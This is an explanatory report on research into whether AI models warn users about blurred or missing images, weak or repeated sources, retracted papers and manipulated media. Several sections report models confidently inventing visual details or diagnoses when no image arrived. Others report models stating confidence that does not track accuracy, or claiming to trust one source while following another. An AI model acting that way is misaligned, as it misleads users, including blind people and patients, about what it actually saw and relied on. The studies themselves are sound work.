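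Models can give the usual answer even when the picture is sharp. Zhou and colleagues also tested pairs of pictures in which one had been edited to change the right answer, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Across 197 pairs, the smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and 6 of the edited ones. They then trained probes, small programs that read information out of a model's internal activity. In about half the cases where the model gave the usual number, a probe could recover the true number partway through the model's processing, before the usual one replaced it, so the model had picked up the edit even though its answer didn't reflect it.

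### Blurring pictures step by step

In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures from twelve sets of test questions in seven steps and put the same questions to three open models at every step. By the last step, the outlines of objects had disappeared. An answer counted as unchanged only if it was the same at every step. The share of unchanged answers was 32.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 28.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48.1% for LLaVA-v1.6-7B. The models did not consistently decline to answer or report that they couldn't read the picture.

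Keeping the same answer can be justified, because heavy blur leaves the colors and rough layout, which are enough for some questions. An answer can also stay the same because the model favors it regardless of the image. Each question in RePOPE, one of the twelve sets, is whether a given object is in the picture. About half the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were right, while accuracy over the whole set fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. A model that drifted toward answering "no" to everything would produce roughly these figures, because it would keep its earlier "no" answers, most of them correct, and switch its "yes" answers to "no".

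*Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed the picture from 300 yes-or-no questions, and most of the models it tested answered "no" to all or nearly all of them. They almost never answered "unknown". This seems worse to me than guessing at random, because "no" sounds like a finding. Someone who asks whether a blurred photograph of a pipe shows a crack will take "no" to mean that the pipe is sound.

### Offering the model a way out

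Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs, reducing visibility to between 250 meters and about 2. They drew a red box around one object in each picture and asked five small models to name it from four options. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 99% of the time in clear pictures, 74% when visibility was 15.6 meters, and 25%, the rate expected from guessing, when it was 3.9 meters. Its average stated confidence was still 90% in the thickest fog.

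The researchers then repeated the questions with one more option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The table shows the results at 7.8 meters, where the models were doing little better than guessing.

| Model | Correct, naming the object | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear", naming the object | Chose "too unclear", yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 38% | 90% | 85% | 1% |
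| InternVL3.5-2B | 31% | 92% | 97% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 36% | 99% | 92% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41% | 72% | 95% | 9% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28% | none given | 100% | 100% |

For the first four models, the extra option worked very well on the naming questions. They chose it more often as their accuracy fell, so something in the model does respond to the degradation. But when the question was "Is the object inside the red box a bicycle?", the same models hardly ever chose the extra option and answered "no" instead.

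SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" on 96% of the naming questions about clear pictures. A warning given that often doesn't help users tell clear pictures from degraded ones, just as flagging every blood sample wouldn't help a doctor find the bad ones. Results at a single level of fog would have hidden this problem and made SmolVLM2 look like the most careful model in the table.

The wording of the option mattered too. When Fauzan and Surya changed it to "I don't know", Qwen3-VL-2B chose that option for 53% of the naming questions at 7.8 meters, down from 85% with the original wording. Asking for a confidence figure helped less. They told two of the models to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure, but the models still averaged 96% and 90% confidence in the thickest fog.

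All five models are small, and the fog was artificial. The pictures were at most 0.2 megapixels, so a current commercial model given the full photograph would probably handle thicker fog. I expect the difference between naming and yes-or-no questions to matter more in practice than the exact distances, because people often ask both kinds.

### A better signal inside the model

A model can write how confident it is in an answer. It also assigns a probability to each token of the answer, which developers can often read directly. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two measures on 100 photographs of food with six kinds of phone-camera fault, including blur, glare and poor light. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% under every condition, whether its answers were nearly always right or mostly wrong.

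The token probabilities were much more informative than the model's stated confidence. In most conditions, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one was above 90%. For stated confidence, the equivalent figure was usually close to 50%. This held for mild and moderate faults. In very poor light, the model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its token probabilities barely moved, and that chance dropped to 62%. The signal failed where a user would most need it, and Ferdous recommends checking the picture before it reaches the model.

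### Do models know what blur will do to them?

A system could also warn users in advance, for example by asking for a sharper photograph before it tries to read a label. To do this, it would need to estimate how much a given fault reduces its accuracy. Kim and Moon showed models three example questions with pictures at one level of degradation, and asked what percentage of 100 such questions the models would answer correctly. For each level, Kim and Moon compared the predicted drop in accuracy from the least degraded level with the actual drop.

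For 27 open models (25 for most of the faults), the results were as follows.

| Fault | Open models tested | Predicted a drop of at least 10 points | Predicted a larger drop than they suffered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower resolution | 27 | 24 | 17 |
| Blur | 25 | 24 | 23 |
| JPEG compression | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| Occlusion (gray blocks over the picture) | 25 | 23 | 18 |
| Noise | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Nearly all the models predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, and most overestimated the drop. A model can predict that blur lowers accuracy in general and still fail to detect, midway through an answer, that a particular picture is too blurred. This may explain why small models stayed confident while guessing in the fog results. Part of the overestimate may come from the scoring, because many models predicted that their accuracy would fall to zero, but a model that can see nothing still gets some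 multiple-choice questions right by luck.

Kim and Moon also tried predicting each model's drop from the average drop of the other open models. For the four faults other than resolution, this average was more accurate than every open model's prediction of its own drop, by a mean of 15 points. The six proprietary models predicted their own drops better than the open models did, but overall no better than the average did. GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions were only 2 points further from the truth than the average, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's only 3. On lower resolution, these two models beat the average by 0.5 and 1.1 points, but it was easy to beat because it fitted them poorly, since they start from much higher accuracy than open models and so can lose more.

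A developer who wants to set a minimum image quality would therefore do better to test several models than to ask one, though asking the best commercial models now gives a usable rough answer.

### Photographs by people who cannot see them

Many blind people now use AI systems to identify food, toiletries and medicines. If an answer seems strange, they usually can't check it by looking at the photograph again, as a sighted user could. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users in the United States, then tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people.

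The study included only photographs that most of a group of sighted workers could describe, so even the flawed ones were usable. GPT-4.1 fully identified 98.5% of the products in good photographs and 74.9% in flawed ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% to 71.7%, and the two open models fell much further, Llama 3.2 90B to 44.1% and Molmo 72B to 36.1%. Flaws tend to occur together, and in photographs that were blurred, badly framed and rotated, GPT-4.1 identified 63.6% of the products. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

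In several of the examples, models filled in missing details. One photograph cut off most of the name on a bag of Tide Pods, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini both completed it correctly. Another cut the word "Sprite" off a box of Sprite Zero. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. Filling in the gaps led to both right and wrong answers, and the descriptions read equally well. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup and said the can had a blue Dole logo.

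The prompt in this study asked the models to avoid vague language, which may have discouraged them from mentioning a fault. The captions therefore show how convincing the errors can be, but they are weak evidence of how often a model without that instruction would warn a user.

The errors can be dangerous. One survey respondent reported that a system identified canned pears as canned peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. More than 45% of the users mostly relied on AI to read medicine labels, and more than half rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person.

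Some of the apps report poor photographs, and users had mixed views on this feedback. Of 47 people who commented on the feedback from one app, Be My AI, 26 were positive. Others said they couldn't tell whether the problem was the light, the angle or the position of the object. "You have to tell someone how to fix it," one wrote, pointing out that many users have been blind since birth. Only six of the 86 were very or extremely confident that they knew why an app had rejected a photograph. Two-thirds of those who answered said taking a good photograph was the hardest part of the process.

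### When the picture never arrives

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often miss even the most extreme loss of detail, a picture that fails to upload. It tested them with questions about pictures in 20 subject areas, without attaching any pictures. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models of late 2025 described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that researchers commonly add in tests, most of the models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

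The invented details can alarm people. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It sometimes answered "normal" or pointed out that there was no image, but overall it more often diagnosed a disease, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could be told that the mole was cancer.

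Whether a model reports a problem with an image depends partly on the question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), when Gemma-4-31B had no picture, it declined to answer 293 of 300 questions about the positions of objects but only 21 of 700 counting questions. Three other open models never declined. Gemma could evidently recognize that the picture was missing, just as the small models could recognize fog, but it usually failed to act on this when asked to count.

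Models may fail to mention a missing picture partly because they can often guess the answer without it. Before building its own test, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions with the pictures removed. For 46% of the questions, at least one model got the right answer. If training rewards correct answers to questions like these, it does little to teach a model to rely on the picture or to mention that it's missing.

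### Speech and scanned documents

Speech recognition software can fill gaps in the same way. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues checked how OpenAI's widely used Whisper model transcribed recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these passages were harmful, for example because they described violence. They were more common when a recording had more silence in it. Whisper has changed since those tests in 2023, so the 1% figure is out of date, but the failure is still instructive. The software calculates a probability that each segment contains no speech, but someone who reads only the transcript never sees it.

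With scanned documents, errors often start in the program that converts the image to text. *Edges Before Embeddings* (Tran Thanh, 2026) describes blurred receipts and invoices that produce garbled text which later software can't distinguish from real entries. This is an observation from practice, and the paper gives no error rate. If the program reads a blurred 3 in a price as an 8, for example, the result is still a valid price. A language model that receives only the text can't detect the blur, so it could report the problem only if the conversion program passed on a warning.

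### Checking the picture before the model sees it

Since models are unreliable at reporting poor input, developers can put a separate quality gate in front of them, a small program that checks each image and either passes it to the model or blocks it. The check for a missing image can be very simple. The system in *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) substitutes an all-black image, detects it with its check for blank images, and declines to answer.

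Tran Thanh built a gate that checks photographs for blur. In a sharp picture, brightness changes abruptly at the edges of objects, and blur smooths out these changes. The gate computes a map of the edges and gives it to a small neural network along with the photograph. The network estimates the probabilities that the picture is sharp and that it is blurred. If the higher probability is at least 0.60, the gate routes the picture as "sharp" or "blurred". Otherwise it labels the picture "uncertain", and a larger model or a person can examine it.

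The gate flagged 96.3% of the blurred test pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were blurred. It takes about 7 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary processor, or 35 for the most accurate version, which examines each picture at five sizes. Either version is far faster and cheaper than asking a large model.

These figures make the gate look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out the pictures it labeled "uncertain". With only two categories, the higher probability can't fall below 0.50, so a threshold of 0.60 gives a picture that label only when the two probabilities are close. A developer can raise the threshold to catch more doubtful cases, but that creates more work for whoever handles them. The test pictures also all came from one collection, where the only blur was from motion. Tran Thanh did not test the gate on documents, and it can't be expected to catch poor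 light or a finger over the lens, let alone a forgery, which may be sharp.

A more basic limit is that a gate of this kind doesn't take the question into account. Rejecting the photograph with glare on the label would have withheld the drug's name, while accepting it would have let through the guess at the strength. It might work better to tell both the model and the user what the gate found, for instance that "the lower half of the label is overexposed", and let the model answer what it can. The model would still have to use that information, and the example of the three-legged ostrich suggests that it might not.

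### What rejection cost in Thailand

IDx-DR, a device that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, reports "insufficient quality" and gives no result if the photographs are too poor. Otherwise, it reports either that the patient should see an eye specialist or that they should come back in a year. The damage can cause blindness, but doctors can prevent much of this if they find it early. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the device for use without a doctor to interpret the photographs. In the trial behind that decision, it could grade the photographs of 96% of the participants.

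Google developed a similar system and tried it in clinics in Thailand, where nurses had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for a reply. The system could reply within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

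The developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong diagnoses, but the clinics couldn't easily meet it. A good photograph of the retina needs a wide pupil, so the room has to be dark. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken.

Under the study's rules, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Some had to travel far and lost wages, with no sign that anything was wrong with their eyes. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and were frustrated when the system rejected blurry images that they could read themselves. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they expected it to cause needless trouble.

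In every one of these cases, the system reported to the nurse that the image was the problem instead of guessing. The harm came from referring every patient whose image was rejected. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would review the rejected image alongside the patient's medical records before deciding whether the patient needed to travel.

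## Do models tell readers when a source is weak, outdated or secondhand?

Weak sources can be hard to recognize because a partisan website can look like a good newspaper, and an article rewritten from a press release can read much like firsthand reporting. Models can often identify the better of two sources when asked, but many still answer as if there were no difference. Researchers have studied how models weigh sources far more than whether models warn readers about weak ones. One study that looked for warnings about retracted and otherwise flawed research papers found none.

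### Tests with real news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a particular figure, and then asked, "What do you think now?" The researchers call the model's first answer its prior and its second answer its posterior. The site's figure was always the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. For example, a model asked how many countries there are in Africa might answer 50. The true answer is 54, so the site's figure would be 18, 27, 54, 108 or 162.

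The 132 sites were real and fell into six groups of 22 that varied in popularity and reliability. The reliability scores combined ratings from several organizations. The model saw only the site's name, so any other information about the site had to come from its training. The questions came from trivia collections, web searches and public statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. The experiment covered 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials.

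Write $P_1$ for the model's first answer, $P_2$ for its second, $C$ for the site's claim and $T$ for the truth. The measures use two quantities, how far the model moved and how much closer to the truth the claim was than the model's first answer:

$$\text{movement} = |P_1 - P_2| \qquad\qquad \text{improvement} = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

In the example, a site that gives 54 offers an improvement of 4, while a site that gives 27 offers one of 4 − 27 = −23. Source discernment is the rank correlation between a model's movement and the site's reliability, and truth discernment is the rank correlation between its movement and the improvement the site offers. Both run from −1 to 1 and are about 0 for a model whose movements are unrelated to reliability or truth. The researchers also matched trials with the same question and claim but different sites, and counted how often the model moved further for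 the more reliable site, scoring a tie as half.

| Model | Source discernment | Moved further for the more reliable site | Truth discernment | Kept a correct answer against a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | 51% | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.029 | 51% | 0.16 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 52% | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 52% | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 51% | 0.22 | 92% |

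None of the 13 models scored above 0.06 on source discernment. A site's popularity had about twice the influence of its reliability, perhaps because models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness, but both correlations were close to zero (0.07 and 0.03). GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4o at separating helpful claims from harmful ones, but worse at source discernment. Reasoning can help a model reject the claim that Africa has 162 countries, but it can't establish whether a particular website checks its facts.

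Some of this indifference is defensible. A model with high confidence in its answer shouldn't change it for any site, and when it keeps its answer for both sites in a matched pair, the tie pulls its score toward 50%. A good record in news reporting is also weak evidence that a site has the right figure for Angola's schools in 1984. But the models often changed their answers, and more often for the worse. In 21.3% of trials, a wrong answer moved closer to the truth, and in 22.1% a wrong answer moved further away. In another 8.2%, the model abandoned a correct answer. Four in five of the claims were false by design, so an ordinary web search should mislead models less often.

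Outside evidence helped most on subjects where the models were already accurate. Across 65 combinations of model and question set, the more accurate a model's first answers were, the more its good updates outnumbered its bad ones (a correlation of 0.58). This is a problem for retrieval, which developers add largely to fill gaps in a model's knowledge.

One version of the prompt asked for a reliability score from 0 to 1 before the new answer, to test whether the models misjudged the sites or judged them accurately but didn't use that judgment in their answers. The scores correlated at 0.41 with the real ratings, so they partly reflected the sites' reliability. Changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with the models' own scores, but at only 0.089 with the real ratings. Asking for a score therefore improved source discernment but left it very low.

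Other prompts had mixed effects. Asking the model to decide first whether its original answer was correct made it better at keeping correct answers. Step-by-step reasoning improved two of the measures related to truth. Telling the model to treat the claim as new evidence and weight it by the site's reliability made it better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones, but it then shifted its answers too much overall and abandoned more correct ones.

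A model might also reasonably discount a user's unverified remark about what a website said. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with two small models, either telling them that they had searched the web themselves and verified the site's claim or showing them the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, no different from before.

The researchers also surveyed 299 American chatbot users. Of the 144 who saw the final wording of the question about sources, 96% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more in response to a more reliable source, and 83% said they would trust a chatbot less if it didn't. Few people would object to a principle worded that way, and what people say about a hypothetical chatbot may not match what they do. The researchers did not ask whether a chatbot should tell users that a source was weak.

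### When the prompt includes the track record

In the experiment with Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol described earlier, Zhang and colleagues wrote each source's track record into the prompt, so the model didn't need to remember anything. All 500 scenarios are fictional. In one, a reference binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its place at 10:00, later reports from two observers conflict, and the model must choose which cabinet the evidence better supports for 14:00. One observer's earlier reports matched later checks in 7 of 8 cases, and the other's in 4 of 8. The researchers asked which observer had the better track record in a separate request, so neither reply could influence the other.

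The table gives results for five of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns show how far each model's choices shifted, in percentage points, when the researchers changed one feature of the evidence.

| Model | Named the better source | Swapping the two track records | Making the evidence clearer | Replacing a shared record with two separate ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
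| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 42.3 |

Zhang and colleagues don't define a correct choice when the reports conflict, but a short calculation suggests one. With two possible answers, an observer who is right half the time provides no information. If the other observer is right seven times out of eight and nothing else favors either answer, that observer's answer has a 7/8 probability of being correct. A model that must choose should therefore follow the better observer every time. Swapping the observers should then always change the model's choice, as it did with GPT-6 Sol.

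The recognition figures also make some models look better than they are. When both observers had identical records, Qwen3.8-27B recognized that they were equal in only 0.3% of cases when both records were good and 3% when both were at chance level. GPT-6 Sol recognized equal records 99% of the time. A model like Qwen3.8-27B might therefore tell a reader that one source is more reliable than another when the two are equally reliable.

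Evidence quality consistently had little effect on the models' choices. For example, a photograph might show a whole identifying tag in the clear version of a scenario, but only the first part of the tag in the other version, with the reading still visible. The models read descriptions of the photographs, not the images. This change shifted no model's choices by more than about 15 points. When asked directly, GPT-6 Sol always identified whether the tag was complete, yet its choices moved by less than 5 points. That may be reasonable, because half a tag can be enough to identify the right object. But someone who relied on the answer would probably want to know that half the tag was missing, and they couldn't learn that from the answer alone.

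The results on independence are more encouraging. The researchers began with one messenger passing on one observation, then had the messenger repeat it, then added another messenger with the same observation, and finally gave the two messengers separate observations. For GPT-5.4, the repetition shifted choices by 2.7 points, the extra messenger by 1.3 and the separate observation by 75.0. GPT-5.4 did much better than the people in *The Illusion of Consensus*, who gave no extra weight to independent sources. Repetition had a larger effect on Claude Opus 4.7, shifting its choices by 17.3 points, compared with 27.0 for a separate observation. The arrangement of the evidence also mattered. When the researchers varied independence together with track records and clarity in another part of the experiment, separate observations shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points.

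Zhang and colleagues then tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. They restated the relevant facts just before the question, either in prose or in a ledger organized by source. In another version, they added a rule to the ledger that the model should consider each source's track record, the quality and timing of the evidence, and whether several reports came from the same observation.

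For Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the track records originally shifted choices by 1.0 point. Restating the facts raised the shift to 25.6 points, adding the ledger made no further difference, and adding the rule raised it to 64.4. Qwen3.6-27B also ended at about 65. Filler text of the same length had no such effect. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B barely responded to track records under any version, though the rule made it more sensitive to whether observations were separate. In a related test, Qwen3.8-27B still ignored the track records after the researchers restated the exact counts. Developers can't assume an instruction that works on one model will work on its successor.

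### Why the two experiments differ

GPT-5 gave reliability almost no weight in one experiment, while GPT-6 Sol followed it perfectly in the other. This may be partly because GPT-6 Sol is newer, but no model appears in both experiments. GPT-5.4, which took the same test as GPT-6 Sol, shifted by only 6.3 points. Newer models aren't always better, since Qwen3.8-27B used track records less than Qwen3.6-27B did.

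The tasks also differ. Ashkinaze and colleagues used real sites, whose reliability the model had to recall, and questions it might already have known the answers to. The binder was invented for the scenario, so the model can use only the reports and the track records supplied with them. It also chooses between just two answers, whereas a model with a numerical answer must decide how much to change it.

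Web search is closer to the test with real sites, because web pages seldom include a record of how often their publisher was right. A developer could add a reliability rating to each page before the model reads it, but the results with the Qwen models suggest that some models would also need explicit instructions to use the rating.

### Official sources and repeated claims

Models prefer some kinds of source even when given no other information about the source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources. Eleven models preferred tables attributed to government agencies or newspapers to those attributed to named individuals or social media users. All 13 preferred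 a table with any source to one marked "No source available", and they tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

Repetition could overturn these preferences. The models initially preferred a government table to one from a social media user. When the researchers printed the user's table twice under the same username, every model switched to the user's version, with an average shift of about 30 percentage points. Attributing the two copies to different users had a similar effect, at 34 points. But when a single copy carried two users' names, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. They were responding mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it.

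Repetition had smaller effects in the binder scenarios, perhaps because they mostly used newer models and stated explicitly which observation each message came from. Search results rarely include that information, so a system that retrieves three pages reprinting one false claim is in a situation closer to the one with duplicate tables. Instructing models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore their original order of preference.

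Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference pointed the same way as the one it had shown when choosing between tables, but was significantly stronger. In 38, it pointed the opposite way. A chatbot may therefore have followed one source even if it tells the user that it trusts the other more.

Two contradictory tables with no sources don't settle the question. The researchers added the option "Can't be answered", which let the models report this, but eight of the 13 gave it a probability of less than 10%. Qwen2.5-32B gave it the highest, 59%, and most models' figures barely changed when the tables had sources. These are older models, and the researchers measured probabilities instead of letting them write replies.

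### Advice from a dog

A model may follow a source even after the user has warned it not to. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. They collected up to 500 responses to each version, which restricted them to small models. The reasoning of one model, Qwen 3.5 2B, included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

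The researchers also told models how often the source of a hint was right, which allowed a comparison with what the model should have done. Each question had four options. If the source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, Bayes' rule gives the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At $r = 25\%$, the source is only guessing, so the model should ignore the hint and the change should be zero. Below 25%, the hint is evidence against the suggested answer. The change should grow by 5.89 as the source's accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, but it grew by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as zero.

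A hint attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about 0.44 on average, enough to take it from 25% to about 34%. A hint attributed to a dog raised the log-odds by at least 2, enough to take the option from 25% to about 71%. When the researchers placed hints inside a mock search result, an explicit warning not to trust the source reduced the hints' effect but did not remove it.

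The models responded correctly to plainer wording, moving away from an option when told that it was *not* the answer. But they failed to infer from "this source is unreliable" that they should discount the source's answer. Larger models may do better, and Guo and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Still, developers who plan to attach warnings to doubtful pages before a model reads them have reason to be cautious, because the page may influence the answer anyway.

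### What kinds of pages do AI answers cite?

A system that chose only good sources would have less to warn its users about. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions to 12 systems and graded the 3,996 pages the systems cited. They scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality, age, and whether the author and owner were identifiable. GPT-5's pages scored highest overall, at 89 out of 100. The top five results from an ordinary Google search ranked seventh, at 80, and the other ten systems scored between 78 and 83. GPT-5 led because it chose more authoritative, neutral and accurate pages, though they scored slightly below Google's on relevance.

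A page's age had almost no correlation with any other score, so choosing reputable publishers offers little protection against outdated pages. On questions that called for fact-checking, the pages the systems cited were the most authoritative but also the least recent. A system would have to check dates to warn readers about age, and the warning would often apply to sources that look excellent.

These scores call for some caution because a language model did the grading, and Jin and colleagues tuned and checked it on only 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand. Its freshness scores differed from the students' by an average of 0.91 points, more than the gap between the freshest and least fresh systems. One of the researchers also works for Gensee, whose search tool came third.

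Human reviewers were less happy with the sources in a study of an Icelandic public information service. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the service before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. One of Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once using an archive of expert articles from 2011 to 2013 and once by searching the web. Five social science students then reviewed many of the answers and flagged sources they considered unfit.

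The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, or 35%. They raised 110 flags on web pages, 87 for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The system cited about six sources per answer, so they flagged roughly one citation in ten. The system had instructions to prefer reputable sources, with a list of trusted sites, but the list had only a modest effect. In a separate test, including it raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. Across all 287 web answers, the system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

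The reviewers commented on 77 of the flagged pages, most often complaining that the outlet was partisan (17 comments) or that the page was an opinion piece (16). In 15 cases, the answer cited a secondary report when the primary source was available, and in 7 the page gave no references of its own. The reviewers could not flag web pages as outdated, so we can't tell from the study how common that problem was on the web. They did flag 18 citations of the archive's articles as outdated, and even the newest articles in the archive were 13 years old.

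A reader would have had trouble spotting the web answers with flagged sources. They didn't differ significantly from the other web answers in whether they addressed the question, stayed on topic or read well in Icelandic. But the reviewers judged 47% of them fit to publish with minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest. The reviewers had looked at the citations, which many users of a public service will not do.

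### Do the answers mention it?

Most of these experiments gave the models no chance to warn readers about a weak source. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked only for a number, and Zhang and colleagues asked only for a letter. In an ordinary conversation, a model that chose the weaker source might have included a warning.

Retracted papers are a clear test of whether models mention such problems, because journals have publicly withdrawn them and researchers don't need to rate the sources themselves. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had other serious problems. The model assessed each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors. When the researchers asked whether claims from retracted papers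 were true, the model gave a positive reply about two-thirds of the time.

GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and a paper's retraction notice may not be in the training data of a model that answers from training alone. Missing a retraction is harder to excuse in a system with retrieval, which can look up each paper in the public retraction database run by Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, before citing it. This would only require a rule that the system check and report the result, without judging the quality of the research.

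The Icelandic system did report one kind of weakness, that its sources didn't contain enough information. It did so in 70% of its answers from the archive but only about 1% of its answers from the web. The web almost always has something on the subject, so the system rarely had to report finding nothing, even when a reviewer thought the material it found was poor. Einarsson and colleagues did not count warnings about individual sources, so their figures don't show how often the system mentioned that a page was partisan or secondhand.

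A chatbot's developer could also show a label beside each link, based on ratings from a company such as NewsGuard, which rates news sites and sells the results. The label would appear even if the model failed to detect or mention a problem, though people disagree about who should do the rating. It would help most with partisan outlets, the most common complaint in Iceland.

But a rating of a whole site, like the letter in the Admiralty code, doesn't show whether a particular claim is reliable. A highly rated newspaper also publishes opinion pieces, repeats other outlets' reporting and leaves old articles online. The system has the text of the page and could mention these things, for example, "This figure comes from a 2013 article that cites a government report I haven't seen." The user would then know to look for the report, and for a newer one.

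## Can models tell when evidence has been manipulated?

In a controlled test, the newest vision-language models were better than most people at identifying AI-generated portraits. Chatbots have done much worse with pictures and videos in the news, and they sometimes call genuine photographs fake. A good forgery has few visible flaws, so the most useful evidence about a picture often comes from outside it.

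### Altered, generated or miscaptioned

Someone who asks "Is this real?" may want to know whether anyone altered the file, whether an AI system generated it, or whether it is genuine but has a false date or place attached. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked the chatbots Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims it was checking and found errors on all three questions. Grok accepted an edited picture of the politician Andy Burnham as genuine. All three chatbots accepted a fake picture of a damaged aircraft window. Grok and ChatGPT said a real video of a fire in Glasgow showed a fire in Tel Aviv.

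In its tests of chatbots, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. Google objected that the tests used outdated models, and OpenAI objected that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the pictures. The tests are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often ordinary users encounter them.

Each question needs different evidence. To show that someone altered a photograph, a checker needs the original or a trace confined to one part of the picture. To show that AI generated it, the checker needs a mark left by the generator or a statistical pattern that runs through the whole image. A false caption leaves no trace in the file. Every frame of the Glasgow video was authentic, so even a perfect forgery detector would have passed it. The only way to correct the caption was to find out where and when the video was filmed.

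### Looking for signs in the picture

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits that 1,667 adults had already judged. A third were photographs, and the rest were AI versions of the same people. The scores weight real and AI portraits equally. In June 2026 the best models scored about 87%, about the same as adults in their twenties and thirties. A month later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for people in their sixties.

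The overall score doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also mislabeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "AI" for 87% of all the pictures, while Llama 4 Maverick labeled almost all of them real. People, on average, didn't favor either answer. The models' answers also changed with the four labeled examples they saw before the test. Across six runs with different examples, the average model changed its answer at least once for about a quarter of the pictures, though some of that was random variation between runs.

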